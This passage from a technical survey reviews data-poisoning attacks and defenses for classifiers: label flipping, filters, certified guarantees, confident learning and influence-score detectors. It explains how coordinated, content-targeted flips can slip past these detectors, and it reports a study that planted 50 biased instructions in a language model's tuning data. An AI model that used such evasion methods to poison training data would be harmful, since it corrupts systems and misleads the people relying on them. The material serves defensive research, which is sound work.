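The older versions of the influence and min-max attacks still raised the error on Enron to around 10%, more than three times the clean error, so Koh and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe earlier attacks as ineffective against the filters. But both versions already kept their points inside the allowed region. Without that constraint, the filters would have easily removed the older influence attack's points.

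Plain label flips were among the earlier attacks, and they were the least effective. Koh and colleagues adapted alfa, an attack that looks for flips with high loss under the clean model and low loss under the poisoned one. The attacker could add test examples with flipped labels to the training set and faced only the centroid filter. The error rose by two percentage points. The rise was small because the flips had little effect on the model, not because the filter removed them, since the attack used only flips that the filter allowed. Koh and colleagues concluded that an attacker seems to need control of the features to do a lot of damage with a few poisoned points.

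I would not extend that conclusion to all label flipping.

The test covered one attack on one dataset and measured only overall error. Adding a flipped copy leaves the original data intact, whereas flipping an existing label also removes a correct example. Under the hinge loss, that removal can as much as double the effect on the model. Attackers with a narrower goal need far fewer flips, as in the attack on truck recordings.

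The filters also remove correct examples. With 3% poisoned data added to IMDB, discarding 5% removes almost 1,300 reviews. If the poison evades the filter, nearly all of these reviews are genuine, and they are the ones the filter scores as most unusual.

### Limits on transfer

The attacks depend on knowing how the defender trains. When the defender used a tenth of the regularization the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error on Enron against the centroid filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. Koh and colleagues also tried a defender who made a single training pass over the data, and one who used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. An attacker could respond by choosing points with a lower loss under the decoy parameters. The attacks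 also assume that training finds the single best set of parameters, which is reasonable for linear models but not for neural networks. Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks work on neural networks.

An attacker who flips labels can still coordinate the flips, for example by flipping most of the labels in a neighborhood of similar inputs, but cannot place points freely because the inputs must already be in the dataset. The average of several emails is usually not an email in the dataset, so the attacker cannot replace scattered flips with copies of one ideal point.

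Coordination may also be a problem for newer filters. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, drop examples whose gradients are isolated from those of the rest of their class. They tested this on slightly altered images, not on label flips. Very similar images with labels flipped in the same way would produce similar gradients, so they would probably not look isolated.

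### A guarantee for filtered data

Testing against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated a limit on the damage from any set of added points that passes a filter. The defender's model minimizes the total training loss, so no other model θ has a lower total on the same data. Every added point that survives lies in the allowed region F. For any θ, it follows that

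> average loss of the defender's model on clean data ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × highest loss of θ anywhere in F

where ε is the number of added points divided by the number of clean ones. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.04 and never exceeds 1.5 within F, then 3% poison cannot push the defender's clean loss above 0.04 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.085. The method searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit. It assumes that the loss on test data is close to the loss on clean training data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter.

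Steinhardt and colleagues studied a filter that combined the centroid and slab rules and knew the true class centers. With 30% added data, the guaranteed maximum error was 7% on MNIST ones and sevens and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB, an attack with 3% added data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter.

In practice, a defender must estimate the class centers from the poisoned data. With 30% added data, an attacker could then shift the centers and rotate the line the slab filter uses, which raised the error to 40% on MNIST and 22% on Dogfish. At 5% or less, both datasets remained safe. Label flips can also shift the centers, since each flip moves a point from one class average to the other. The guarantee does not directly cover them, because it assumes that the training set still contains every clean example.

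### Guarantees against label flips

Certificates designed for label flips give the number of flips that a particular prediction can survive, as the nearest-neighbor certificates do, without filtering anything. An early method from Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) considers many random relabelings of the training set and predicts the class that wins most often. A few extra flips by an attacker barely change the odds. This method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips. On MNIST, its accuracy without an attack was below 60%.

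*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to over 300 flips. Their method splits the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. One flip affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote for "cat" and 100 vote for the runner-up, an attacker needs at least 300 flips to tie the vote.

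The inputs are trustworthy in this setting, so all the classifiers can share features learned without labels from the whole dataset. Against an attacker who can add or delete whole examples, the corresponding method certified half of the CIFAR-10 images against only nine changes. This is further evidence that label flippers are much weaker than attackers who control the inputs.

The vote count assumes that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates the fewest flips that would change each classifier's vote to each other class, or a lower bound on that number. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would change the winner with the fewest flips in total. Suppose ten classifiers vote eight to two, ties go to the current winner, and each vote takes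 60 flips to change. The certificate based on the vote count alone guarantees the result against three flips. The attacker needs to change four votes, which takes 240 flips, so the new certificate guarantees the result against 239.

With this method, a few large parts can work better than many small ones. For strongly regularized classifiers, the table gives the number of label flips that at least half of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

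| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

With weak regularization, more parts instead give stronger guarantees. The CIFAR-10 median of 219 is lower than the 300-plus in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which used different classifiers, so the improvement is only over using many parts with the same type of classifier. But a single classifier trained on all the data had some certified CIFAR-10 predictions at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while the 2020 method certified none beyond 500.

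Fewer parts should also help with rare examples. If CIFAR-10 had a subgroup of 100 unusual images, splitting the data into 1,000 parts would leave at least 900 classifiers without any labeled examples of it. The vote could then be wrong on that subgroup even without an attack, and a certificate would only guarantee that the wrong answer is stable. With ten parts, each classifier would have about ten labeled examples from the subgroup.

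The 2026 results are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training reduces to a simpler calculation. For ordinary networks they are approximate, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider. The method can also use looser certificates for finite-width networks, which still gave much stronger guarantees on CIFAR-10 than counting votes alone. These certificates are slow to compute, so the experiments used only a few parts.

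## Confident learning

The certificates limit the damage from label flips, but they leave the flipped labels in the data. Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels, designed for the mistakes of ordinary annotators. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how often each class gets each wrong label across the whole dataset, then use the estimate to decide which examples to delete. They released the method as a free software package, cleanlab.

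### From probabilities to deletions

The method needs the given labels and, for each example, a model's probability for every class. To stop the model from memorizing the labels it judges, Northcutt and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, trained on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every example had held-out probabilities. Any classifier that outputs probabilities will do. The method then has four steps:

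1. For each class j, average the probability of j over all the examples labeled j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
2. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, pick the one with the highest probability. That is the example's likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
3. Count the examples with label i and likely true class j, and call the number C[i][j]. This table is the confident joint. Entries off its diagonal count suspected label errors.
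4. Calibrate the table, so that each row adds up to the share of the dataset that has that label:

> Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] / total of row i) × (nᵢ / n)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples labeled i, and n is the size of the dataset. Q[i][j] estimates the share of all examples that have label i but belong to class j.

The separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the spam probability of every email. It would then predict "spam" for many legitimate emails, and comparing its predictions directly with the labels would flag them all. But the spam threshold also rises by 0.2, so the extra confidence cancels out.

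Northcutt and colleagues tested five rules for choosing what to delete:

- **Plain comparison:** flag every example whose label differs from the model's most probable class. This is their baseline, and it uses no thresholds.
- **Confident joint:** flag every example counted off the diagonal. This is the default.
- **Prune by class:** for each label i, use Q to estimate the number of errors, and flag that many of the examples labeled i, starting with those whose label has the lowest probability.
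- **Prune by noise rate:** for each pair of classes, flag n × Q[i][j] of the examples labeled i, starting with those where the probability of j exceeds that of i by the most.
- **Both pruning rules:** flag only the examples that the previous two rules both select.

The defender deletes the flagged examples and trains a new model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost correct examples.

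### A worked example

Take 200 emails, half labeled "spam" and half labeled "ham", the usual word for legitimate email. Of the 100 labeled spam, 90 have a spam probability of 0.9 and ten have 0.1. Of the 100 labeled ham, 95 have a ham probability of 0.9 and five have 0.2. The thresholds are

> t_spam = (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.82
>
> t_ham = (95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.865

The ten emails with doubtful spam labels each have a ham probability of 0.9, which is above the ham threshold of 0.865, so the method counts them as ham. The five emails with doubtful ham labels each have a spam probability of 0.8, just below the spam threshold of 0.82. Their ham probability is also too low, so the method leaves them out.

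| Given label | Likely spam | Likely ham | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ham | 0 | 95 | 5 |

Calibration then scales the 95 counted ham emails up to 100, so Q contains no false ham labels. Both pruning rules take their numbers from Q, so they miss the same five emails. The plain comparison would catch them, because the model gives each a higher probability of being spam than ham.

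After deleting the ten ham emails mislabeled as spam, the defender gives each remaining ham email a weight of 1.1, because an estimated 110 of the original 200 emails were ham and only 100 of those are left.

### When the method finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the confident joint finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if three assumptions hold:

1. The chance of a flip depends only on the true class. In symbols, P(label i | class j, input x) = P(label i | class j) for every x. All spam emails are then equally likely to get the label "ham", whatever they contain.
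2. The model's probabilities equal these flip rates. If 20% of spam gets the label "ham", the model gives every spam email a spam probability of 0.8.
3. Correct labels dominate. Examples of class j get label j more often than any other label, and they get it more often than examples of any other class do.

The proof depends on where the thresholds fall. Under the first two assumptions,

> tⱼ = Σₖ P(label j | class k) × P(class k | label j)

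This is a weighted average of the rates at which the classes get label j. By the third assumption, class j has the highest of these rates, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. So every example that truly belongs to class j reaches tⱼ. An example from another class might reach tⱼ too, but it also reaches its own class's threshold, and its predicted probability for that class is higher, so step 2 puts it in the right class.

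A second theorem allows the model's probabilities to be wrong for every example, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold and no example reaches two thresholds. The theorem covers many imperfect models, but its conditions come close to assuming the result. A hard example can easily cross another class's threshold, and the method would then count its correct label as an error.

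The theorem's permitted error range also shrinks to zero when flips go in only one direction, although Northcutt and colleagues describe it as never doing so. If an attacker relabels spam as ham and nobody relabels ham as spam, every email labeled spam really is spam. The spam threshold then equals the probability that the flipped emails should have, so any flipped email that scores below it escapes detection. In practice, more than half of the flipped emails may still reach the threshold, since a few very low scores can pull the average below most of the scores.

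### Flips aimed at one type of message

An attacker who chooses emails by their content breaks the first assumption. Suppose the data has 100 spam and 100 ham emails, and 20 of the spam emails advertise a fake lottery. Suppose also that the model is as good as possible, so its probabilities for each type of email match that type's label frequencies in the data. The attacker relabels some spam as ham.

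| Emails flipped | Their spam probability | Spam threshold | Flips the confident joint finds | Flips the plain comparison finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random spam emails | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 lottery emails | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 lottery emails | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0, and it flags the 8 correct lottery labels |
| All 20 lottery emails | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Random flips lower the spam probability of all spam emails, so the threshold drops too. Flipping only lottery emails lowers the spam probability of just those emails, while the other 80 spam emails keep the threshold too high for the flipped ones to reach. Both attacks flip 20 emails, which is 20% of the spam, and leave correct labels in the majority. They differ only in that the second chooses emails by their content.

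Four flips would do little harm, since a model trained on the data would still classify lottery emails as spam, but twelve are enough to make it misclassify them.

Cross-validation doesn't help if the attacker has flipped the labels of all 20 lottery emails. With four folds, each model still trains on about 15 of them and learns that lottery emails are ham. A model that fits the labels more accurately will only predict the false label with more confidence.

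Ordinary mistakes often break the assumption too, because people mislabel difficult examples more often than easy ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a dog photograph losing contrast. The fur and snout fade until only a silhouette is left, which looks like a black cat, so the dog is more likely to be mislabeled than one in a clear photograph.

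There is much less theory for errors that depend on the input. *Label Noise* (2024) proves nearly matching upper and lower limits on how well any method can learn from such labels. It finds that training as if every label were correct is nearly optimal in the worst case. The lottery example suggests why. If all 20 lottery emails are labeled "ham", the dataset looks exactly as it would if lottery emails were legitimate, so no analysis of that dataset alone can tell the two cases apart.

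A defender therefore needs information from outside the suspect labels. When Northcutt and colleagues cleaned WebVision, a set of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, they used probabilities from a network trained on ImageNet and not on WebVision's labels. Finding the errors then took three minutes on a laptop. They did this for speed, but such a network also can't have learned an attacker's flips in the new data. The defender does need a model already trained on the same classes, with labels the attacker couldn't reach.

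### The original tests

None of the following benchmark tests included an adaptive attacker. On CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues flipped labels at random, at rates that depended only on the class, so the tests satisfied their main assumption by design. In one setting, they gave 40% of the images wrong labels and ruled out 60% of the possible class-to-class flips. A network trained on these labels reached 57.3% accuracy. Deleting the examples flagged by the confident joint raised this to 86.9%, compared with 73.6% for the best of seven rival methods. With 70% wrong labels, the same deletion rule gave an accuracy of only 34.5%.

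These results were strong at the time, but the deletions also removed many correct labels. With 20% of labels wrong and 20% of the possible confusions between classes ruled out, the confident joint found 88% of the errors, but 30% of the labels it flagged were correct. That amounts to about 12,600 deleted images, about 3,800 of them correctly labeled. Pruning by class found 93% of the errors, but 35% of the labels it flagged were correct.

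Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images by hand. They found problems with 58%, including plain errors, images that show several objects, and classes that overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile". Deleting all the flagged images removed about 10% of the training set and still slightly improved accuracy.

They also tested the method on Amazon reviews, using the star ratings as labels and a simple linear classifier. After 50 passes through a million reviews, accuracy was 84.4% without cleaning and about 90% with it. This test favored the method, however. They had enriched the training set with some 244,000 reviews that the confident-learning rules had already flagged, because the reviews otherwise contained few errors. Many of the errors in the data were therefore ones the method was known to find.

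Later comparisons are less one-sided. Pickler and colleagues included four confident-learning rules in their benchmark and found that no method was best in every case. The most reliable method was a simpler score, which averages each example's class probabilities over all the passes of a single training run and measures how far the most probable other class exceeds the given label. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that the performance of even strong systems built on confident learning varies a lot between datasets and types of noise.

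### Adding a measure of uncertainty

A network can give a class a high probability even when it has little basis for the prediction. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore used Monte Carlo dropout, replacing the usual probabilities with averages over five runs of the same network, each with a different random set of units switched off. If the prediction changes from run to run, the averaged probability spreads over several classes.

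One variant adds a second threshold based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The confident joint counts an example only if its entropy is no higher than the average for the class. Other variants take a majority vote among the five runs or among several detection methods.

Jakubik and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in four image datasets, changing each one to a similar class. About half of the flipped airplane labels became "bird" and the rest "ship". But every airplane image had the same chance of having its label flipped, so these errors also depended only on the class. The table gives the results with 5% of labels flipped. The original method here is pruning by noise rate. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

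| Dataset and method | Images deleted | Deleted labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found | Accuracy without cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 6,820 | 33.7% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with entropy | 3,862 | 55.7% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 15,860 | 14.1% | 89.6% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with entropy | 9,425 | 20.5% | 77.4% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
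| Tiny-ImageNet, original | 31,669 | 13.0% | 82.5% | 59.8% | 56.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with entropy | 23,174 | 16.5% | 76.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% |

The original method deleted nearly a third of Tiny-ImageNet to remove about 4,100 wrong labels. Every variant reduced accuracy on that dataset at all three flip rates. The flips had barely reduced the model's accuracy, so cleaning could recover little and risked removing many correctly labeled images. More generally, the method worked worst where the network was least accurate to begin with.

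The entropy threshold helps mainly by deleting fewer correctly labeled examples. On CIFAR-10 it cut the number of correctly labeled images deleted from about 4,500 to 1,700, while the number of flips it missed rose from about 200 to 350. That trade-off is good for random errors but could be bad against an attacker who needs only a few dozen flips, as in the attack on truck recordings. An attacker could also exploit the threshold by flipping the labels on about half the examples of one type. The model's predictions for the whole type would then be uncertain, and the confident joint would be even less likely to count the flips.

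On average across the datasets, the methods that found errors more accurately also produced more accurate final models. This may not hold for attacks. In Dey and Islam's experiments, confident learning was one of the detectors that had a higher AUROC but produced a more compromised model.

### Calibrating the probabilities

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) calibrated each model's probabilities on a separate set of examples before looking for wrong labels. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the emails it gives a spam probability of 0.8 are spam. They used either Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, or isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape.

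The tests covered 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by simple rules, such as calling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The errors these rules make depend on the input, which makes them a harder and more relevant test than random flips, but nobody chose them to evade a detector. The tests used a linear classifier and a simplified version of confident learning that scores each example by the average held-out probability of its label and doesn't build the confident joint.

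Without calibration, this score often failed. On nine of the 19 datasets, the final model's test loss was the same, to two decimals, as with no filtering at all. Platt scaling lowered the loss on 14 datasets and raised it on three, and isotonic regression lowered it on 12 and raised it on four. The largest gains were striking:

| Dataset | No filtering | Uncalibrated score | Isotonic calibration | All wrong labels removed |
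|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spambase | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Calibration also reduced the tendency to flag examples from small classes. A simpler correction, which subtracts each class's average confidence much as confident learning's thresholds do, made little difference, lowering the loss on six datasets and raising it on five. So calibration may also help the full confident learning method, although Chibane and colleagues did not test this.

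These gains depend on trusted labels. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit leveled off in the hundreds. But when the calibration labels came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, the results were about the same as without calibration. Chibane and colleagues conclude that calibration seems beneficial whether or not its labels are clean, but that comparison doesn't support the conclusion for faulty labels. They also used clean validation data to choose how many examples to delete, from 10% to 90% of the training set.

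Even with trusted labels, calibration probably wouldn't reveal the lottery attack. Calibration adjusts the model's confidence across a whole class, and 20 lottery emails would barely affect the fitted curve. If the model has learned to classify lottery emails as ham, they will still have some of the highest ham scores after calibration.

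## Influence scores for finding flipped labels

Influence scores estimate how much each training example changed the model, whereas confident learning checks each label against the model's prediction. The defender could measure an example's influence exactly by removing it, retraining, and seeing how much the loss changes on that example or another one. This would take 50,000 training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images, so influence methods estimate the change from a single run.

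### The influence function

Let θ be the parameters of the trained model and L(z, θ) its loss on an example z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. Statisticians worked out the influence function in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the influence of a training example z on a test example t as

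> I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ. The training gradient on the right measures how strongly z pushes the parameters in each direction. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the training loss is flat. The test gradient converts that change into a change in the loss on t. If I(z, t) is positive, giving z more weight would raise the loss on t, so z is harmful to t. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n.

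The derivation assumes that training found the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. All practical methods also approximate the Hessian, because even a network with 11 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries. Zhu and Cangelosi checked one approximation by training networks on 100 random halves of the data and comparing their outputs with what the scores predicted. On four image datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect.

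TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, does without the Hessian. A training step on z lowers the loss on t if the two gradients point the same way and raises it if they point in opposite directions. TracIn adds up these effects over training. The usual version works from saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

> TracIn(z, t) = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z, θ_c) · ∇L(t, θ_c)

Here θ_c is the parameter vector at checkpoint c, and η_c is the learning rate, or step size. The sign is the opposite of the influence function's, so a positive score means that z helps.

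### Two ways to rank suspects

A defender with a trusted set can average the influence of each training example over the trusted examples and inspect the most harmful ones first. A defender without one can use self-influence, which measures an example's effect on its own loss:

> self-influence of z = ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

TracIn computes an example's self-influence by summing, over checkpoints c, the learning rate η_c times the squared length of the example's own gradient. An isolated flip usually scores high because the examples around it all pull the model toward the correct label. Ordinary examples score low because many others support their labels. Hard examples and members of small groups often lack that support, so they can score high even when their labels are correct.

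Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam dataset in which they had flipped a random 10% of the labels. They simulated an inspector who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected every flipped label, which repaired the dataset with fewer checks than ordering the emails by training loss or at random. On the original MNIST digits, with no added flips, Zhu and Cangelosi looked at the 20 images with the highest self-influence and judged 16 of them mislabeled or ambiguous. Automatically deleting such high-scoring images would also remove ambiguous digits whose labels are correct.

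Self-influence may not be worth its cost when plain loss is available. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that it has a better theoretical basis than loss, but they did not compare the two. To save time, many studies compute TracIn only on a network's last layer, where the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the feature vector. Self-influence is then

> Σ_c η_c × (size of the prediction error)² × (length of the feature vector)²

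If the feature vectors have similar lengths, this ranks examples by their average error over training, which a defender can record with almost no extra computation. Pickler and colleagues' most reliable detector was also a simple average of predictions over one training run. The full inverse Hessian adds information about how unusual an input is, which is probably why Koh and Liang's method did better than plain loss.

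### Tests on random flips and human errors

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared self-influence with three scores that use a trusted set, all computed with TracIn on the last layer, on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best at finding labels flipped uniformly at random, with 10% of labels flipped in the main test. It did worse at lower flip rates, and much worse when the flips affected only one class, especially for networks trained from scratch. Some of that decline occurs because precision automatically falls as flips become rarer, but a targeted attacker would also choose to flip a small number of labels in one class.

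The worst of the four scores was the plain sum of an example's influence over the trusted set. Myrtakis and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, because an example can lower the loss on some trusted examples and raise it on others. A simpler explanation may be that the ranking was reversed, since they describe treating examples with high totals as the most suspicious, although a high total in TracIn means that the example lowers the loss overall.

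Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, had more success with a score that measures a training example's harm to other examples. They kept only the fours and nines from MNIST, relabeled a random 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network. Then they averaged each training image's influence over the test images that the network misclassified. At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels (roughly 1,070) and only 0.4% of the correct ones (42), a precision of about 96%.

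The method worked less well on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed the labels of 20% of the scans showing fluid around the lungs to negative. Scans with flipped labels still tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped much more with those of unflipped scans. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues count this as better than chance, given a flip rate of 20%, but at that rate ten random picks would include at least three flips about a third of the time. The flip rate across all training scans was lower than 20% because they flipped only positive scans, but a single example is still weak evidence.

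Influence scores also change from one training run to the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network twice on the same MNIST images, changing only the order of two of them. One image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. Their method therefore measures an example's influence throughout training. At each stage, it measures how well a batch's gradients match the gradient of a test example, both with and without the training example in the batch. The score is how easily a statistical test can tell the two sets of measurements apart.

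f-INE barely improved detection of random flips. With 20% of MNIST labels flipped, its recall was only 0.05% better than TracIn's and 3.8% better than that of ordinary influence functions. It helped more in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to the model's tuning dataset. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs. But a defender would still have to read a fifth of the dataset and would miss up to 40% of the poison. This attacker also wrote entire instructions and answers instead of only changing labels.

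The best results on human errors come from a method that needs a trusted set. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, found that influence scores become unreliable once a network has fitted its noisy labels. They therefore train the network further on trusted data. They look for a flat minimum, meaning parameters that can change slightly without much increase in the loss on the trusted examples. At such a point the average trusted gradient is close to zero, so the ordinary formula gives almost every training example a score near zero. Their replacement is

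> score of z = ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H_trusted⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This score has the same form as self-influence, but both the parameters and the Hessian come from the trusted data. In effect, it measures how badly a label fits a model trained on correct labels.

Ye and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair standard images with labels from human annotators. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC.

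| Labels | Influence function | TracIn | GEX | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, fewest errors | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10N, most errors | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.63 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.57, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.85 |

GEX, an earlier influence method, did better on one measure for CIFAR-100N, but it needed 32 rounds of tuning. With one round, its AUPRC on that dataset fell to 0.84. The new score can also be used to relabel images, by choosing the class with the most helpful score. Relabeling accuracy was 86% on the CIFAR-10N label set with the most errors and 71% on CIFAR-100N.

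All the competing methods in these tests were influence estimators. A defender who has already tuned a network on trusted labels could instead use the network's plain loss to find wrong labels and its predictions to replace them, which might work about as well.

Nobody in these tests chose label flips to avoid detection. The flips were random, sometimes within one class, and the human errors were accidental.

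### How a group of flips hides

Suppose ten identical inputs have the true label +1, and a single value θ is fitted to their labels by minimizing the squared error. The best θ is the average label. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient for an example is θ − y and the Hessian is 1, so self-influence is the squared residual, (θ − y)². The last column shows the influence function's estimate of how much one flipped label harms the fit to a trusted example with the same input and the correct label +1.

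| Labels flipped to −1 | Fitted value | Residual of a flip | Residual of a correct label | Harm of one flip to the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single flipped label is easy to find because its self-influence is 3.24, compared with 0.04 for each correct label. With five flips, self-influence cannot separate flipped labels from correct ones. With six, correct labels score higher than flipped ones (1.44 against 0.64), so a defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples removes correct labels and strengthens the attack. Ranking by plain loss fails in the same way because loss depends on the same residuals.

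The trusted example helps for longer. With up to nine flips, every flipped label has a positive harm score and every correct label has a negative one. But the harm score of each flipped label shrinks after the fifth flip and reaches zero at the tenth, even though the model is then as wrong as it can be. Exact retraining would not reveal the problem either, because if the defender removes one of the ten flipped labels, the other nine still give a fitted value of −1.

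A network can treat similar images almost as if they were identical. Myrtakis and colleagues tested something close to this case by adding images from a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing among handwritten digits, and giving them all one of the existing labels. A network learned to classify these images under the wrong label with 100% accuracy, and none of the four influence scores could separate them from the clean data.

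The trusted set also has to include the kind of input under attack. If an attacker flips the labels on lottery emails and the trusted set contains none, the flips may not measurably worsen the model's performance on any trusted example. Further training on that set might not correct the model on lottery emails either.

### Renormalized influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe a group effect, in which related poisoned examples lower one another's loss. Standard influence scores multiply by the training gradient, which is small when the loss is small, so they underestimate the influence of examples that the model fits well. For the usual binary classification losses, Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to the model's output.

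In one experiment, a network was trained on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The network classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 training zeros caused those predictions. Yet none of the four standard methods tested for scoring influence consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples, and the influence function ranked frogs highest.

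Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives a score called GAS:

> GAS(z, t) = Σ_c η_c × cosine of the angle between ∇L(z, θ_c) and ∇L(t, θ_c)

The full formula also divides by the batch size, which does not affect the ranking. In the ten-input example, the flips and the correct labels push the fitted value in opposite directions, so the new score separates them equally well with one flip or nine. With ten flips, the gradients at the best fit are zero and so have no direction, but earlier checkpoints would still show which way each label pushed. In the test with airplanes and zeros, renormalization raised the AUPRC of the standard methods by up to 25 times.

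GAS needs a test input to start from, and a defender usually doesn't know which input the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for it as follows:

1. For each test input the defender cares about, take the model's own prediction as its label and compute GAS for every training example.
2. Look for an unusual number of very high scores. Ordinary inputs have scores that roughly follow a bell curve, while a target has an extra cluster at the top.
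3. For the most unusual input, delete the training examples with extreme scores, retrain, and repeat until the model's prediction changes.

This needs no trusted labels, but the defender has to include the target among the inputs examined. If the second step is mistaken and the model's prediction was correct, the third step deletes good data until the model gets the input wrong. An attacker could try to provoke this, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on deletions, after which a person investigates.

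They tested the deletion step on four published attacks, starting from a randomly chosen target.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in speech recordings | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Pixel or noise pattern in images | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Altered film-review text | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Slightly altered images | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

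Attack success on the chosen target always fell to zero because the procedure continues until it does, so the results on other targets of the same attack are more informative. Success on these fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image pattern. Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The neighbor filter of Peri and colleagues deleted an average of 4.3% of the clean data against the same type of attack as in the last row.

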